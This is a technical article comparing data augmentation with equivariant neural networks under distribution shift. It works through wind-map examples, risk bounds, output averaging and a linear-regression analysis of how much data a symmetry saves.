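# Data augmentation and equivariant networks: how each generalises under distribution shift, and what theory says about the difference

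## Symmetry, distribution shift and the two ways of teaching a model a symmetry

Many prediction tasks have a symmetry, meaning a change to the input that alters the correct answer in a known way or leaves it unchanged. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small shift to the left. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. There are two main ways to teach a model a symmetry. Data augmentation trains an ordinary model on transformed copies of the examples, with the answers transformed to match. An equivariant network has the symmetry built into its architecture, so the symmetry holds for every setting of the weights.

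Both ideas predate modern deep learning. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) traces augmentation to a 1992 method for generating artificially degraded images, and built-in translation symmetry to the neocognitron, a 1980 vision network. The choice between them matters most under distribution shift, when the training and test data have different distributions.

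### A map of wind arrows

A square map shows the wind as an arrow at each of four weather stations, to the east, north, west and south of its centre. Four rotations carry the square onto itself, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They form a group, which is a set $G$ of reversible transformations that can be combined without leaving the set. For example, two quarter-turns make a half-turn, and a 270-degree turn undoes a 90-degree one. The number of elements is $|G|$, here 4. If $gx$ is the input $x$ after the transformation $g$, the orbit of $x$ is the set of all its transformed versions, $\{gx : g \in G\}$. The orbit of a wind map usually contains four maps.

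Turning a wind map takes two steps. Suppose the arrow at the eastern station points north. A quarter-turn anticlockwise carries that arrow to the northern station, and it must also turn the arrow, which now points west. Anyone who moved the arrow but left it pointing north would have drawn a different wind: the original blows around the centre of the map, the botched copy straight out from it. In the notation of Wang, Walters and Yu (2020), in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, the turned field at a point $p$ is

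$$(gw)(p) = R\,w(R^{-1}p),$$

where $R$ is the rotation matrix. One finds the place that $p$ came from, reads off the arrow there, and turns it. A temperature map needs only the lookup, because a temperature has no direction.

Skipping the second step can break the symmetry and reduce accuracy. SFNO, a neural network for data on a sphere, is equivariant by construction for scalar fields such as temperature, but its wind forecasts do not follow a rotation. *Dandelion* (2026) ran SFNO on the same simulated jet at six tilts and rotated the forecasts back for comparison. The six forecasts disagreed, because a rotation mixes the two wind components while SFNO treats them as unrelated scalars. In *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2026), a network that took wind as a true vector field forecast global winds six hours ahead with 44.9% lower mean squared error than a counterpart fed the two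 components as separate scalars, and with 34.9% fewer weights. The paper used the same held-out days to choose the model and to score it, so the reduction in error may be somewhat overstated.

With the action on maps settled, the two central definitions are short. A function $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(gx) = g\,f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } x,$$

and invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$. Over flat, featureless ground, a six-hour wind forecast is equivariant: turn today's map and the forecast turns with it. The average wind speed on the map is invariant. Trained models often satisfy these equations only roughly, and the equivariance error, the size of $f(gx) - g\,f(x)$, measures by how much they miss. Some researchers report its average over inputs and transformations, others its worst case, and a model can have a tiny average and a bad worst case.

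### The two learning rules

Let the training set be $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$, and let the loss $\ell$ score a prediction against the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks*, write the two symmetric alternatives side by side for forecasting. Without their extra weights for time steps, the rules are

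$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{augmentation:}\quad & \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} \ell\big(f_\theta(gx_i),\, gy_i\big)\\
\text{equivariant network:}\quad & \min_{\theta \in \Theta_E}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\Theta_E$ contains only those weights that make $f_\theta$ equivariant. The inner average in the augmentation rule is the orbit-averaged loss. Hardly anyone writes out the whole sum. The usual program draws a random transformation for each example at each training step, and Chen and colleagues show that the resulting gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the orbit-averaged loss. For infinite groups, such as all rotations of the plane, an integral replaces the sum. Full augmentation uses every transformation in $G$; partial augmentation uses only a sampled subset $S$.

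The rules are closer than they look. Suppose the loss does not change when prediction and answer undergo the same transformation, as squared error does not under rotation. Then for an equivariant model

$$\ell(f(gx), gy) = \ell(g f(x), gy) = \ell(f(x), y),$$

so every transformed copy gives the same loss as the original. Wang, Walters and Yu concluded in their 2020 paper that augmentation adds nothing to the training of an equivariant network. It follows, too, that both rules minimise the same orbit-averaged loss, one over all models and the other over equivariant models only.

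The two methods sometimes give the same answer. In a toy problem from Chen and colleagues, the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from a single draw, knowing that the distribution is symmetric under a change of sign. If the draw is 1.7, ordinary fitting gives a mean of 1.7. The constrained rule gives 0, the only mean a sign-symmetric normal distribution can have. Augmentation adds the copy −1.7, and the best fit to the pair is also 0.

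Agreement is not guaranteed. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) points out that augmentation aims for a low averaged loss, not a symmetric function, and that the trained model need not be even approximately invariant. However, augmentation has the practical advantage of needing only a way to apply $g$ to an example. For the mixture of shifts, rotations, shears and colour changes common in image work, it is unclear how to describe $\Theta_E$. Augmentation also works with operations such as cropping, which cannot be undone and so do not belong to any group.

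### How a layer enforces the constraint

An equivariant network usually gets its symmetry from weight sharing. Return to the four stations, with a temperature at each, and consider one linear layer that maps four temperatures to four outputs. Unconstrained, it has a $4\times4$ matrix $W$ of 16 weights. If $P$ is the matrix that moves each reading one station anticlockwise, equivariance requires $WPx = PWx$ for every $x$, hence $WP = PW$. Entry by entry, this means that the weight from station $n$ to station $m$ must equal the weight from the turned $n$ to the turned $m$. With the stations in the order east, north, west, south, only one pattern is left:

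$$
W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & c & d\\ d & a & b & c\\ c & d & a & b\\ b & c & d & a \end{pmatrix}
$$

Each output combines its own station with weight $a$, the next one anticlockwise with $b$, the opposite one with $c$ and the next one clockwise with $d$. The layer now has four weights instead of sixteen, and it keeps the symmetry whatever values training gives them. For example, a reading of 1 at the east alone gives outputs $(a,d,c,b)$, and a reading of 1 at the north alone gives $(b,a,d,c)$, the same outputs shifted by one station. *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos, 2017) gives the general recipe for any finite group that permutes the inputs and outputs of a layer. An invariant layer with a single output must satisfy $WP = W$, which forces all four weights to be equal, so the layer can only add up the readings and scale the total.

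Wind arrows work similarly. Each station has two components, so the full matrix has 64 weights. The constraint ties these in groups of four, which leaves 16 free. Some tied weights have opposite signs because a quarter-turn sends the components $(u,v)$ to $(-v,u)$.

A chain of equivariant functions is itself equivariant, so a network is equivariant if every function in it is, including the nonlinear functions between the linear layers. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, preserves the symmetry when applied to the temperature at each station but breaks it when applied to wind components. It leaves an eastward arrow $(1,0)$ unchanged but maps the same arrow after a half turn, $(-1,0)$, to $(0,0)$. Designers of equivariant networks therefore choose hidden layers on which the group only permutes the numbers, or use special nonlinearities.

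### Output averaging

It is also possible to leave training alone and repair the model afterwards. Output averaging runs the trained model on every transformed copy of a test input, undoes the transformation on each answer, and takes the mean:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} f(gx).$$

For the wind map, one would forecast from all four orientations, rotate the four forecasts back and average them. The result is exactly equivariant, whatever $f$ is. If we replace $x$ with $hx$ and write $k = gh$, then $g^{-1} = hk^{-1}$, and because $k$ runs through the whole group as $g$ does, the average at $hx$ equals $h\bar f(x)$. For invariant tasks, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) show in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that the averaged function is the closest invariant function to the original in mean square, provided that all members of an orbit are equally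 likely in the data.

Averaging over a group $G$ takes $|G|$ runs of the model per prediction. This is easy for the four quarter-turns but impossible for a continuous group, where one has to sample transformations and accept an approximate symmetry. Lyle and colleagues prove that averaging never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex (the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses) and the members of each orbit are equally likely. They rank averaging above augmentation, and augmentation above using neither.

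### Risk and the bounds on it

Statements about generalisation concern data the model has not seen. Most of the theory assumes that examples are i.i.d., independent and identically distributed: each comes separately from one fixed distribution $P$, so that the probability of the whole sample is a product, $P(x_1,y_1)\cdots P(x_n,y_n)$. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh draw,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

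and its excess risk is the amount by which this exceeds the risk of the best model in a stated class $\mathcal F$,

$$R(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal F} R(f').$$

An equivariant network can have low excess risk relative to the best equivariant model and still perform badly if no equivariant model suits the task.

Nobody can compute the risk from a finite sample, so theorists prove generalisation bounds, upper limits that hold with high probability. Many contain the Rademacher complexity of the model class. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i = \pm1$ to each training example and ask how well the losses of some model in the class can line up with the signs:

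$$\mathcal R_n = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\right|.$$

A class that can match random signs can fit noise. For losses between 0 and 1 and i.i.d. data, the standard bound in the form Chen and colleagues give is as follows: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of the trained model $\hat f$ satisfies

$$R(\hat f) - \min_{\theta\in\Theta} R(f_\theta) \;\le\; 2\mathcal R_n + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

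With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.027, so the complexity term usually decides whether the bound is useful. If the class is flexible enough to produce any pattern of losses of 0 and 1 on the sample, $2\mathcal R_n$ is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative. A symmetry helps by shrinking this term. Chen and colleagues prove that orbit-averaging the loss never increases the complexity when the data distribution is exactly symmetric.

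With bounds of this sort, method A can have a smaller upper bound than method B and still have the larger error. Elesedy and Zaidi add that even if building in the symmetry lowers the worst-case complexity, it may bring no gain on many common distributions.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) defines a transformation shift as drawing $(x,y)$ from the training distribution and testing on $(gx, gy)$, so the test examples are training-type examples moved along their orbits. For example, a forecasting model might be trained on maps with westerly winds and tested on the same maps after a quarter-turn. The symmetry determines the right answer on the new input from the right answer on the old one.

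Temporal drift is a change in the distribution of a time series over time. Wind statistics, for example, differ between summer and winter and between decades. Rotating old maps does not reproduce these changes. Drift also undermines the i.i.d. assumption, and the theory for it needs a sequential version of Rademacher complexity and a discrepancy term for the gap between past and future risk.

Other shifts involve neither the group nor time. For example, a hospital may buy a new camera with different noise and colour response, and no rotation turns the old camera's pictures into the new one's. Neither a rotation-equivariant classifier nor one trained on rotated copies has any guarantee on the new pictures. Whether a shift counts as a transformation shift depends on the choice of $G$. If the new camera only made every picture uniformly darker, and $G$ included changes of brightness, the change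 of camera would count as one. Real test sets often combine several kinds of shift.

### Two ways a symmetry can fail

Distributional symmetry breaking means that some input $x$ and its transformed version $gx$ are not equally likely, so $p(x) \neq p(gx)$. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coffee mug, which nearly always stands upright in photographs, whereas a baseball appears in any orientation. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so the labels are invariant to rotation even though the distribution of photographs is not. Lawrence and colleagues note that most theorems on the benefits of augmentation and equivariance assume there is no distributional symmetry breaking, and much of their paper is about measuring it.

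Functional symmetry breaking occurs when the true function $f$ is not equivariant, meaning $f(gx) \neq g f(x)$ for some $g$ and $x$. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (Wang, Hofgard and colleagues, 2023) lists gravity among its physical causes. Suppose a video frame shows a plume of warm air rising through a room, and the frame is turned on its side. The plume in the turned frame would still bend upwards, so its future is not the turned future of the original. An exactly equivariant network must then be wrong about at least one of the two frames, however much data it gets. It is less clear whether the digits 6 and 9 are an example of functional breaking. Lawrence and colleagues count them as distributional breaking, on the grounds that they are distinct shapes that merely look alike after a half-turn, and that a good classifier can separate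 them.

These distinctions raise narrower questions. Does a model keep its accuracy on orientations missing from its training set? How many examples does a symmetry save in linear regression, where we can calculate the answer, and how much of that saving remains when we augment with only some of the transformations? Does a neural network trained on augmented data become equivariant? When do both methods do harm because the data or the task breaks the symmetry? For time series, what can replace the i.i.d. bounds, and which method has the tighter bound? Does that method also forecast fluids, oceans and pushed objects more accurately? For rigid bodies and molecules, does a large enough unconstrained model make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

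## Test inputs that are transformed copies of training inputs

Return to the model trained on maps of westerly wind and tested on the same maps after a quarter-turn, which makes the wind southerly. Let $P$ be the training distribution and write

$$R_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell\big(f(gx),\,gy\big)$$

for the risk when $g$ moves every test example. The identity $e$, which leaves everything in place, gives the ordinary risk $R_e$. Low risk on the new maps means a low $R_g$ at one particular $g$, and the two methods control that number in different ways.

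### Exact symmetry gives equal risk

If $G$ leaves the loss unchanged, an equivariant model has the same loss on every transformed copy of an example. Averaging over $P$ gives

$$R_g = R_e \quad\text{for every } g\in G.$$

The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so the equality holds for a randomly initialised network as well as a trained one. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves the same for models that predict the next state of a simulated world. The equality also means that any i.i.d. bound on $R_e$ bounds every $R_g$, even if the training set contains no southerly wind. The losses are equal on each example, so the result still holds if each test map has its own rotation.

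Without the condition on the loss, an exactly equivariant model can have a different loss on a transformed input. Suppose a forecaster penalises north–south errors four times as heavily as east–west ones, with loss $\Delta u^2 + 4\Delta v^2$. A forecast that is wrong by $(1,0)$ has loss 1. Rotating the input and the answer by a quarter-turn changes the error to $(0,1)$ and the loss to 4. Squared error has a similar problem if $G$ contains changes of scale, because doubling both the forecast and the answer quadruples the loss.

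The equality also holds only for transformations in the built-in group. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tested image classifiers on the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees and the worst small shift for each image. Ordinary networks trained with a suitable penalty beat a network equivariant to quarter-turns, reflections and shifts. That network has no guarantee for a 20-degree turn, so the result does not conflict with the theorem.

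Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images rotated by −90 to 90 degrees and tested them on the remaining angles. A network designed to be invariant to quarter-turns reached 55.6% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for a plain network. Every test angle is a training angle plus 180 degrees, and the built-in group includes half-turns, so an exactly invariant network would score equally well on both halves of the circle. The same design reached 96.8% when training and test images covered all angles. The network as built was therefore almost certainly not exactly invariant. One common cause is a final layer with separate weights for each pixel position. Rotating an input and comparing the outputs is a quick way to check for invariance, and Wang treats his own flat error curves mainly as this kind of check on the code.

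### How far the risk of any other model can move

A model that is only roughly equivariant has a weaker guarantee. Let

$$\delta_g = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(gx) - g f(x)\big\|_1$$

be its average equivariance error at $g$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the components. Santos-Escriche and colleagues make two assumptions. The loss must again be unchanged by $G$, and it must be Lipschitz in the prediction: for some constant $L$, changing the prediction from $u$ to $v$ changes the loss by at most $L\|u-v\|_1$. Now compare the prediction $f(gx)$ with $g f(x)$, the prediction an equivariant model would have made:

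$$\big|\ell(f(gx), gy) - \underbrace{\ell(g f(x), gy)}_{=\,\ell(f(x),y)}\big| \le L\,\big\|f(gx) - g f(x)\big\|_1.$$

Averaging over the data gives

$$|R_g - R_e| \le L\,\delta_g.$$

The paper gives only the upper bound, $R_g \le R_e + L\delta_g$, but the same step also gives the lower bound, $R_g \ge R_e - L\delta_g$. If the loss is the straight-line distance between the forecast and true arrows, then $L = 1$. A model with a risk of 0.5 metres per second and an equivariance error of 0.2 metres per second at a quarter-turn therefore has a risk between 0.3 and 0.7 metres per second on the turned maps.

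Some familiar losses need more care:

- Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, satisfies the condition with $L=1$ when the model outputs raw class scores.
- Squared error has no finite $L$ unless predictions and answers are bounded. If all their components lie in an interval of length $B$, then $L = 2B$ works.
- Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 when the top class changes, however small the change in scores. There $|R_g - R_e|$ is at most the fraction of inputs whose predicted class changes under $g$.

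The bound can be very loose. Suppose the correct forecast is still air, but a model forecasts a wind of 1 metre per second northward on the original map and, after its output is rotated back, 1 metre per second eastward on the rotated map. Its equivariance error is large, but its risk is the same on both maps.

The bound also applies to only one $g$ at a time. *EquiVLA* (2026) measured the equivariance error of GR00T N1.5, a robot-control model, at eight rotations 45 degrees apart and found that the error grew steadily from 0 to 180 degrees. Checking such a model only at 45 degrees would greatly underestimate its error at 180 degrees.

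### A low average can hide a bad orientation

Full augmentation over a finite group minimises the training version of

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} R_g.$$

If test examples arrive in uniformly random orientations, $A$ is exactly the test risk and augmentation aims at the right target. If they all arrive in one unfamiliar orientation, we need a bound on a single term of the sum. Losses are non-negative, so no term can exceed the whole sum:

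$$R_g \le |G|\,A.$$

The factor $|G|$ cannot be improved without further assumptions. With eight rotations and an average loss of 0.02, the losses add up to 0.16, and one rotation may account for all of it. At most two of the eight can have a loss of 0.08 or more.

Augmentation can favour a model that does badly at one rotation. Suppose model 1 has a loss of 0.16 at one rotation and 0 at the other seven, while model 2 has a loss of 0.03 at all eight. Augmentation picks model 1 because its average loss is lower, but model 2 is better for test inputs at the bad rotation. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) explain in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* that training on all the copies is enough if some model in the class makes no errors under any transformation, because an average error of zero means zero error under every transformation. Otherwise,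 minimising the average can leave a high error under the worst transformation.

Their remedy is to minimise $\max_g R_g$ directly. The algorithm trains a model, raises the weight of the transformations on which it does badly, and trains again. With $|G|$ transformations and tolerance $\varepsilon$, it takes $8\ln|G|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or about 1,660 training runs for eight rotations and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so it is mostly of theoretical interest. The data requirement is more encouraging, because Montasser and colleagues prove that their sample-size bound for the worst case is no larger than the standard one for ordinary learning. This holds when the transformations are linear, as rotations of an image's pixels are, and the network starts with an unrestricted linear layer. However, the maximum can be a poor target too. If every model has at least 49% error on one transformation, a model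 with 49% error on that transformation and 1% on the others scores the same as a model with 49% error on all of them.

A still stricter test picks the worst transformation separately for each example. Suppose a classifier fails on each of eight images at a different one of the eight rotations. Applying the same rotation to all the images produces one error in eight, so $R_g = 1/8$ for every $g$, but choosing the worst rotation for each image produces an error on all eight. Yang and colleagues train on such worst-case transformations, and prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model class, every minimiser of the per-example worst-case loss is invariant across the transformed copies of each image. For an exactly equivariant model, all of these risks are equal.

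Output averaging closes the gap without new training. If the loss is convex and unchanged by $G$, the averaged model $\bar f$ satisfies

$$\ell(\bar f(x), y) \le \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ell\big(g^{-1}f(gx),\,y\big) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ell\big(f(gx),\,gy\big).$$

The ordinary risk of $\bar f$ is therefore at most $A$, and because $\bar f$ is equivariant, its risk at every other $g$ is also at most $A$. In the example with eight rotations, running the model eight times per prediction lowers the upper bound on the risk at any one rotation from 0.16 to 0.02. This argument holds even if the training distribution is not symmetric.

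How much averaging helps depends on how unequal the answers were. For squared error under rotations, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, show that the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$A = R_e(\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big\|g^{-1}f(gx) - \bar f(x)\big\|^2.$$

The last term is an average equivariance error. In a network that predicts forces on atoms and has no built-in symmetry, this error fell to about 0.1% of the held-out loss within 10,000 training steps. Averaging could therefore lower that network's loss by only about 0.1%.

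In practice, augmented models usually do much better than the worst case. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained an ordinary image classifier with rotations of up to 180 degrees either way. The classifier's accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% over the four quarter-turns, whereas an equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6%. Wang's augmented forecasting models had errors 1.06 to 1.46 times as large on unseen orientations as on seen ones.

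### What continuity adds

For a continuous group the factor $|G|$ is infinite, so a low average error alone gives no useful bound on the error at a single rotation. A classifier with an average error rate of 0.02 over the full circle could fail on every image at all rotation angles within a 7.2-degree window.

Smoothness rules out such narrow spikes. Suppose the risk changes by at most $K$ per degree of rotation, and let its peak be $M$. At a distance of $d$ degrees from the peak the risk is still at least $M - Kd$, so the graph of the risk contains a triangle of height $M$ and base $2M/K$. The triangle has area $M^2/K$, and the whole area under the graph is $360A$. Provided the triangle fits on the circle,

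$$M \le \sqrt{360\,K A}.$$

With $A = 0.02$, the risk at any angle cannot exceed 0.085 if $K = 0.001$, or 0.27 if $K = 0.01$. $K$ depends on how sharply the network's output responds to small changes of input, and nothing in the augmentation objective limits this sensitivity. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) treats average and worst-case symmetry errors as comparable up to moderate constants, but only because it restricts itself to very smooth functions, in this case polynomials.

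The triangle argument also relies on the circle having a finite length, because there is no uniform distribution over all shifts along an infinite line. Montasser and colleagues take a single training point at 5 with the label "minus", which should keep its label under shifts of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner that trains on finitely many of these shifts may return a threshold rule that switches to "plus" just beyond the largest one. That rule makes no training errors but is wrong at every larger shift.

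### Equal error can be high error

A model that always forecasts still air is exactly equivariant and has the same risk at every rotation, but its forecasts are useless. Wang's trained models are a less extreme case. The equivariant model for three-dimensional data had an error of about 0.43 at all orientations, on a measure where a model that predicts no change scores 1.

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, classified 300 objects, each a cloud of points in space, at 144 combinations of rotation axis and angle. Two equivariant networks had accuracies of 0.873 and 0.843 at every combination, but this exact consistency did not make them the most accurate. RIConv++, a network that first converts the points into rotation-invariant features, did best, with accuracies between 0.907 and 0.947. The best of five ordinary networks trained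 with wide rotation augmentation averaged 3.7 points below RIConv++, compared with 5.4 and 8.4 points for the equivariant networks. With only 300 objects, the ordinary network's narrow lead over the better equivariant network is uncertain, and the other four ordinary networks scored below that equivariant network.

Augmentation with a wider range of rotations lowered the score of one ordinary network, DGCNN, on unrotated objects from 0.950 to 0.847.

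### Shifts that leave the orbit

If no $g$ produces the shift, as with the hospital's new camera, an equivariant network still has the same risk on rotated new pictures as on upright new ones, but equivariance does not relate that risk to the risk on the old camera's pictures.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that networks with built-in rotation invariance can be more sensitive to noise in the point positions. They measured how much a network's internal description of an object drifted as the noise increased. On one standard set of objects, the drift was 0.537 for RIConv++ and 0.105 for the ordinary DGCNN, and the three rotation-invariant networks were among the most fragile on four of the five datasets. Training explained part of this. After the researchers added a penalty for changing the description under rotation, noise and hidden surfaces, RIConv++ tied with the best ordinary network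 at 0.823 average accuracy on a separate benchmark of corrupted objects. The gains from that training were narrow. Across ten networks, accuracy rose by 10.5 points on partly hidden objects, which resembled the training views, but fell by 1.4 points on objects surrounded by stray background points, where the networks already scored only about 30%.

Built-in and learned symmetry also differ in how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, as the layer with temperatures at four stations shows. Suppose that on every training map the east and west readings are equal, and so are the north and south readings, so that each input has the form $(p,q,p,q)$. A quarter-turn gives $(q,p,q,p)$, which has the same form, so augmentation adds no new kind of map. On these maps, an output of the unconstrained layer with weights $w_1,\dots,w_4$ depends only on the sums $w_1+w_3$ and $w_2+w_4$. Training can fit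 these sums perfectly, which makes the equivariance error zero on all the training maps and their copies. But plain gradient descent never changes the differences $w_1-w_3$ and $w_2-w_4$, which keep their random starting values.

A new map that is warm in the east and cold in the west, $(1,0,-1,0)$, gives the output $w_1-w_3$, which training left at its random initial value. The quarter-turned map gives $w_2-w_4$, an unrelated value also left over from initialisation, so the symmetry that the layer learned does not hold for this map. In the weight-shared layer, $WP = PW$ is an identity between matrices, so it holds for every input. The new map gives the outputs $(a-c,\,d-b,\,c-a,\,b-d)$, and its quarter-turn gives the same four numbers moved round by one station. However, the training maps determined only $a+c$ and $b+d$, so these numbers are also arbitrary, and the constrained layer's answers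 may be wrong in all four orientations even though they are consistent.

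## Linear regression with an invariant target: how much data a symmetry saves

Equal risk in every orientation is useful only if the risk is low, and lowering it takes data. A common rule of thumb is that using a symmetry with $|G|$ transformations helps as much as having $|G|$ times as many examples. We can check this rule exactly in linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

### Three estimators

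Suppose each of the four weather stations reports five quantities, such as temperature and humidity, and the task is to predict the average rainfall over the map. The input $x$ is a list of $d = 20$ numbers. A quarter-turn moves each station's readings to the next station and leaves the average rainfall unchanged. The data follow

$$y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad x \sim N(0, I_d),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x$ and has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Readings at real stations would be correlated, but independence keeps the algebra short.

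The target is invariant, so $g\beta = \beta$ for every $g$. As in the invariant layer described earlier, each quantity therefore has the same coefficient at all four stations, which leaves $d_0 = 5$ free coefficients. The invariant coefficient vectors form a $d_0$-dimensional subspace, and the projection $P_0$ onto it replaces the four coefficients of each quantity with their mean. Because the components of $x$ are independent with variance 1, the excess risk of an estimate $\hat\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2$.

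Start with ordinary least squares, which ignores the symmetry. If $X$ is the $n \times d$ matrix of inputs and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ the vector of noise values, then $\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\boldsymbol\varepsilon$. The expected squared length of this vector is $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $\mathbb{E}(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For standard Gaussian inputs and $n > d+1$ that mean matrix is $I_d/(n-d-1)$, so the excess risk is

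$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

Output averaging turns the prediction $\hat\beta^\top x$ into $(P_0\hat\beta)^\top x$. Since $P_0\beta = \beta$, the new error is $P_0(\hat\beta - \beta)$, and only $d_0$ of the $d$ directions contribute:

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d_0}{n-d-1}.$$

The constrained estimator allows only invariant coefficients from the start. This is ordinary least squares on $d_0$ features, here the five sums over stations, so $d_0$ replaces $d$ throughout:

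$$\frac{\sigma^2 d_0}{n-d_0-1}.$$

Lawrence and colleagues derive all three risks for more general Gaussian inputs, and show that output averaging can do worse than plain least squares if the inputs are not symmetrically distributed. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weather example gives these excess risks:

| Training examples | Ordinary least squares | Averaged output | Invariant coefficients only |
|---|---|---|---|
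| 25 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| 500 | 0.042 | 0.0104 | 0.0101 |

Averaging always divides the risk by four here, because it removes the error in 15 of the 20 directions. But fitting all 20 coefficients at once makes the estimates of the five that matter less accurate, and averaging doesn't correct this. The averaged estimator with $n$ examples has the same risk as the constrained one with $n - 15$. This difference of 15 examples is large when $n = 25$ but hardly noticeable when $n = 500$.

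Ordinary least squares needs 197 examples to match the constrained estimator's risk with 50. The ratio is 3.94, and it tends to $d/d_0 = 4$ as the sample grows. There are also four rotations, so the rule of thumb is almost exactly right in this example.

### Full augmentation gives the constrained estimate

Augmentation leaves all 20 coefficients free, but in this linear problem it ends up at the same answer as the constraint. To see why, split any candidate $\beta$ into its invariant part $\beta_0 = P_0\beta$ and the remainder $\beta_\perp$. Rotating the input doesn't affect the prediction from $\beta_0$, because $(gx)^\top\beta_0 = x^\top\beta_0$. The prediction from $\beta_\perp$ does change with $g$, but it averages to zero over the group. The cross term in the square therefore vanishes, and the orbit-averaged loss on one example is

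$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big(y - (gx)^\top\beta\big)^2 = \big(y - x^\top\beta_0\big)^2 + \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big((gx)^\top\beta_\perp\big)^2.$$

The last term can only add to the loss, so the minimiser has $\beta_\perp = 0$ and the problem reduces to least squares over invariant coefficients. The same argument works for ridge regression, because its penalty $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$ splits into $\lambda\|\beta_0\|^2 + \lambda\|\beta_\perp\|^2$.

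So full augmentation has an excess risk of 0.11 at 50 examples, not 0.17. Lyle and colleagues ranked averaging above augmentation, the reverse of the order here. The two results are consistent because their comparison holds the trained model fixed, whereas augmentation here changes which coefficients training selects.

### The theorem of Elesedy and Zaidi

Elesedy and Zaidi prove an exact gain from output averaging for any predictor $f$, linear or not. If the error is squared, the target equivariant and the input distribution symmetric, then

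$$R(f) - R(\bar f) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \bar f(x)\|^2.$$

This identity is the earlier decomposition of the average loss $A$ over all transformed copies, because $R(f) = A$ when the inputs are symmetrically distributed. The gain is strictly positive unless $f$ was already equivariant on essentially all inputs. If the inputs are not symmetrically distributed, $R(f)$ can be smaller than $A$, in which case the identity fails.

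For least squares with Gaussian inputs and $n > d+1$, they calculate the expected gain as

$$\frac{\sigma^2(d-d_0)}{n-d-1},$$

which is 15/29, or 0.52, in the weather example with 50 examples. This is the difference between 0.69 and 0.17. The theorem compares a trained model with its own average, and says nothing directly about a model trained under the constraint, which gains another 0.06. For an equivariant target with several outputs, $d - d_0$ becomes the number of weights minus the number of free weights under the constraint. For a layer that maps four temperatures to four outputs, that is $16 - 4 = 12$.

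With fewer examples than coefficients, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. Elesedy and Zaidi analyse the shortest one, which gradient descent finds when started from zero. With 10 examples, no noise and $\|\beta\| = 1$, this solution has an excess risk of 0.50, and by their formula averaging lowers it by 0.18 to 0.32. The constrained estimator has five unknowns and ten exact equations, so its risk is zero. Their formula also gives an infinite expected gain when $n$ is within 1 of $d$, because least squares has infinite expected risk there.

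### The size of the group is not what counts

The agreement between $d/d_0$ and $|G|$ in the weather example depends on how the rotations act. The two numbers differ widely in Elesedy and Zaidi's two extreme cases. If the target is unchanged when we reorder the 20 inputs in any way, all coefficients must be equal and $d_0 = 1$. That group has $20!$ elements, about $2.4\times10^{18}$, but the saving in data is at most about a factor of 20. If the target is unchanged when we flip the sign of one input, only that input's coefficient must be zero, so $d_0 = 19$. That group has two elements, but the saving is only about 5%.

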